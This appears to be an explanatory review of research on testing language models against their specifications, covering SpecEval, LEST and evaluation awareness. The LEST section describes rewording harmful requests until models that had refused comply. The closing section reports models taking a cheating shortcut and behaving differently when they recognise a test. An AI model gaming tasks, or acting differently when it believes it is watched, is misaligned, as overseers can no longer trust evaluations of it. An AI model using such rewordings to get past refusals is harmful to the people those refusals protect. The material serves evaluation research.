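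The grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric. It scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers, which may have raised its score. Its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could also easily be due to chance, since the test used 596 conversations.

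Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight conversations by importance or by how often such situations occur. The suite also has fewer than three conversations per clause. A model that violates a clause in 20% of relevant conversations would pass three independent tests of that clause about half the time. The suite can show broad differences between models, but it provides little evidence about whether a model follows any one clause.

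### SpecEval step by step

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, automated most of the work of turning guidelines into tests. They used the April 2025 Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and Google's rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Select a statement, such as the instruction to be "rationally optimistic".
2. Have GPT-4.1 propose ten scenarios that would test it, such as a student who wants encouragement after failing an exam.
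3. Have GPT-4.1 write prompts for each scenario, answer them, and score the answers from 1 to 5. Use the results to choose new scenarios, for three rounds in all.
4. Keep 20 prompts for the statement. The researchers also checked a small random sample of all the prompts by hand.
5. Collect answers to these prompts from every model under test.
6. Give a judge model the statement, examples of good and bad answers, and the new answer. The judge marks the answer as compliant or not and explains why.

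This produced 2,360 prompts for 118 statements. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their main measure uses a developer's model as both the tested model and the judge, on the theory that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's guidelines by the model's own judgement.

| Developer | Statements | Prompts | Answers judged compliant |
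|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each comes from a different document and a different judge. Google's figure is the hardest to interpret, because Chan is unsure whether Sparrow's rules still apply to Google's models. OpenAI's Spec supplied examples of good and bad answers, but for the other two documents the researchers expanded the statements and wrote the examples, so those judges were partly applying the researchers' interpretation.

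The paper also gives two different accounts of how the researchers chose prompts. According to the main text, they sampled evenly across the scores from 1 to 5, but according to the algorithm, they kept prompts on which GPT-4.1 scored below 3, then filled any remaining places with the next lowest-scoring prompts. If they followed the algorithm, the test over-represents prompts that GPT-4.1 answered badly, which would lower its score relative to other models.

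### Checking the judges

Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the answers. GPT-4.1 was the strictest and Gemini the most lenient, and both slightly favoured their own answers. Two judges could differ by more than nine percentage points on the same model and document, which is about half the gap between Anthropic and Google.

The researchers also paid three people to label 60 answers, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

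κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the three pairs of people, it was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Between a person and a judge model, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.34.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to the large share of compliant answers, which can indeed lower kappa. If two raters each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85%, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.17. They also point out that each person agreed with the judges at least as well as with the other people. But when people barely agree with one another, their labels are a poor standard for checking a judge, so the experiment does not show that the judges were accurate.

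Several judges can also make the same mistake. One statement requires the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. All three judges failed three models for explaining CPR to a person waiting for an ambulance beside an unconscious friend. The answers violated the statement's wording but served its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the imprecise statement and the judges' narrow reading of it. A person reading the failed answers could catch this problem, which a second judge would have missed.

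### Testing the claims in system cards

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested claims from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their method, LEST, covers claims about self-harm and mental health, violent and harmful content, and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers identified 56 of them as safety claims.

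Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by prompting. Most of the others concerned something a user cannot observe, such as the model's internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat. The researchers compared the 29 claims with 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that models should refuse. For 17 of the claims, at least one request tested the behaviour described. The other 12 had no relevant request, even though the benchmark covers the same broad topics.

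Refusal is also the wrong oracle for some claims. For example, one claim is that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse, so a compliant answer would support it. The table shows how few claims were left.

| Claims | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claims found | 31 | 25 | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Of these, refusal is a suitable oracle | 8 | 3 | 11 |
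| Of these, the benchmark has a relevant request | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Of these, people confirmed a contradiction | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests, though the benchmark is public and developers may have trained the models on it. LEST then reworded the requests automatically by replacing words with near-synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, changing the grammatical person, paraphrasing whole sentences, or substituting one social group for another. Filters removed versions that were ungrammatical or too different from the original, leaving 1,836.

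A test failed if a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded version. Three automated judges voted on each answer and flagged 312 failures. Three researchers then checked whether each reworded request kept the harmful intent and whether the model had complied, and they confirmed 19 of the failures (6%).

In 159 of the flagged cases, the rewording had changed the intent, so the model may have been right to answer. In another 94, the model had not really complied. The remaining 40 were unclear, or the researchers disagreed about them. Even if all 40 were genuine failures, 81% of the flags would be false alarms.

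Checking a random sample of rewordings would not have revealed the problem, because 89% of a sample of 150 kept the original intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. A rewording that makes a request harmless is much more likely to get an answer, so the bad tests are concentrated among the apparent failures. The researchers did not check answers that the judges had marked as refusals, so they may also have missed real failures.

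### Whether the study read the claims fairly

The main result, contradictions of 6 out of 9 claims, depends on how the researchers interpreted each sentence. One claim comes from the Claude card's discussion of BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias. Claude often declined to answer even when it had enough information. According to the card, this made Claude less informative but did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs.

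Moshood and colleagues read the last part as a general claim about Claude. They counted it as contradicted when Claude listed offensive terms for an ethnic group in response to a reworded request. But the sentence describes what happened when Claude declined to answer BBQ questions, so a list of slurs given in reply to a different kind of request does not contradict it. Anthropic may well not want that answer all the same. Without this claim, the result would be 5 out of 8.

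The other contradictions also rest on little evidence. Researchers confirmed only one failure by Claude on self-harm and mental health but counted four claims on that topic as contradicted, so the same answer must have counted against all four. Five of the six contradictions, these four and the BBQ claim, therefore depend on two answers. At least ten of the 19 confirmed failures, including six by Claude on violent and harmful content, contradicted none of the nine claims.

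The three researchers also often disagreed about which claims they could test by checking whether a model refused (kappa 0.46, the lowest for any of their decisions). A better procedure would have people outside the study, ideally including the card's writers, agree on what would contradict each claim before anyone sees the models' answers.

None of this makes the 19 answers harmless, but the share of claims contradicted is a poor measure of how often the models fail. The 19 confirmed failures are about 0.6% of the 3,417 tests in which the two models had refused the original request. Relying on the automated judges alone would have given a figure of 9%.

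### Metamorphic tests on ordinary tasks

LEST's rule that rewording a harmful request should not turn a refusal into compliance is a metamorphic relation. Testers can use similar relations for everyday tasks such as answering questions or classifying reviews. CheckList's invariance tests also use metamorphic relations. Moshood and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues, who collected 191 relations from earlier research on language processing and tried a representative subset on large language models.

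The method has no fixed false-alarm rate, because the rate depends on the model as well as on the rewording. Let v be the share of rewordings that preserve the meaning, e the model's failure rate on those, and c how often its answer changes when the meaning has changed. If the comparison of answers is itself reliable, the share of reported failures that are false is

(1 − v)c / ((1 − v)c + ve).

Suppose 90% of rewordings preserve the meaning, and half of the others change the correct answer. If a model fails on 20% of the rewordings that preserve the meaning, about 22% of the reported failures are false. If a better model fails on only 2% of them, about 74% of its reported failures are false. A set of rewordings that worked well on an older model can therefore produce mostly false failures on a better one.

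LEST's false-alarm rate is not a good estimate for ordinary tasks, because LEST's judges had to recognise compliance with a harmful request, which is harder than comparing two one-word labels. Two free-text summaries can use different words and both be correct, so a program that compares them word for word will report a failure almost every time. Using a judge model instead introduces that model's own errors.

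Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. When Moshood and colleagues repeated each flagged prompt four times, the judges labelled about 80% of the new answers as compliant. Testers should repeat the original prompt too. If the model sometimes complies with it, the rewording may not have caused a change from refusal to compliance.

### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods rely on a model responding to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. Recent models often recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do.

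peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task and took only a couple of days, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

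Models can also do worse in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, on long tasks where the model had to respond properly to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

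The researchers then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming its purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This may explain why peralice's line, which mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, had such a large effect on Fable 5.2.

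A simple calculation shows how recognition can distort a measured failure rate. If a model fails at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it does not, and it recognises a share t of the tests, the measured rate is

ta + (1 − t)b.

With peralice's figures of 7% and 34%, a model that recognised half of its tests would have a measured rate of 20.5%. If it behaved in real use as it does in unrecognised tests, its actual rate would be 34%.

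Testers who see only the outputs cannot measure t reliably, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has used white-box tools to look for signs of this recognition inside its models. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema finds almost no estimate in the card of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, which readers would need to correct the audit's results.

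A specification can require a model to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. Under the October 2026 Spec, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when there are signs of a test. Testers can run a task with and without such signs and compare the results. However, the model may still recognise the version without them as a test, so finding no difference would not show that it behaves the same way in use.

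SpecEval and LEST did not measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested. LEST's confirmed failures still show that the models can produce those answers, which is enough to contradict a claim that they never do. The pass rates are less informative because they may apply only to conversations that look like tests, and Hsu and Arnesen's results show that they can be too high or too low. Measuring the error requires comparing test results with similar decisions from real use, and usually only the developer has those records. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, and Chan proposes that developers regularly publish how well their models follow their guidelines after release.
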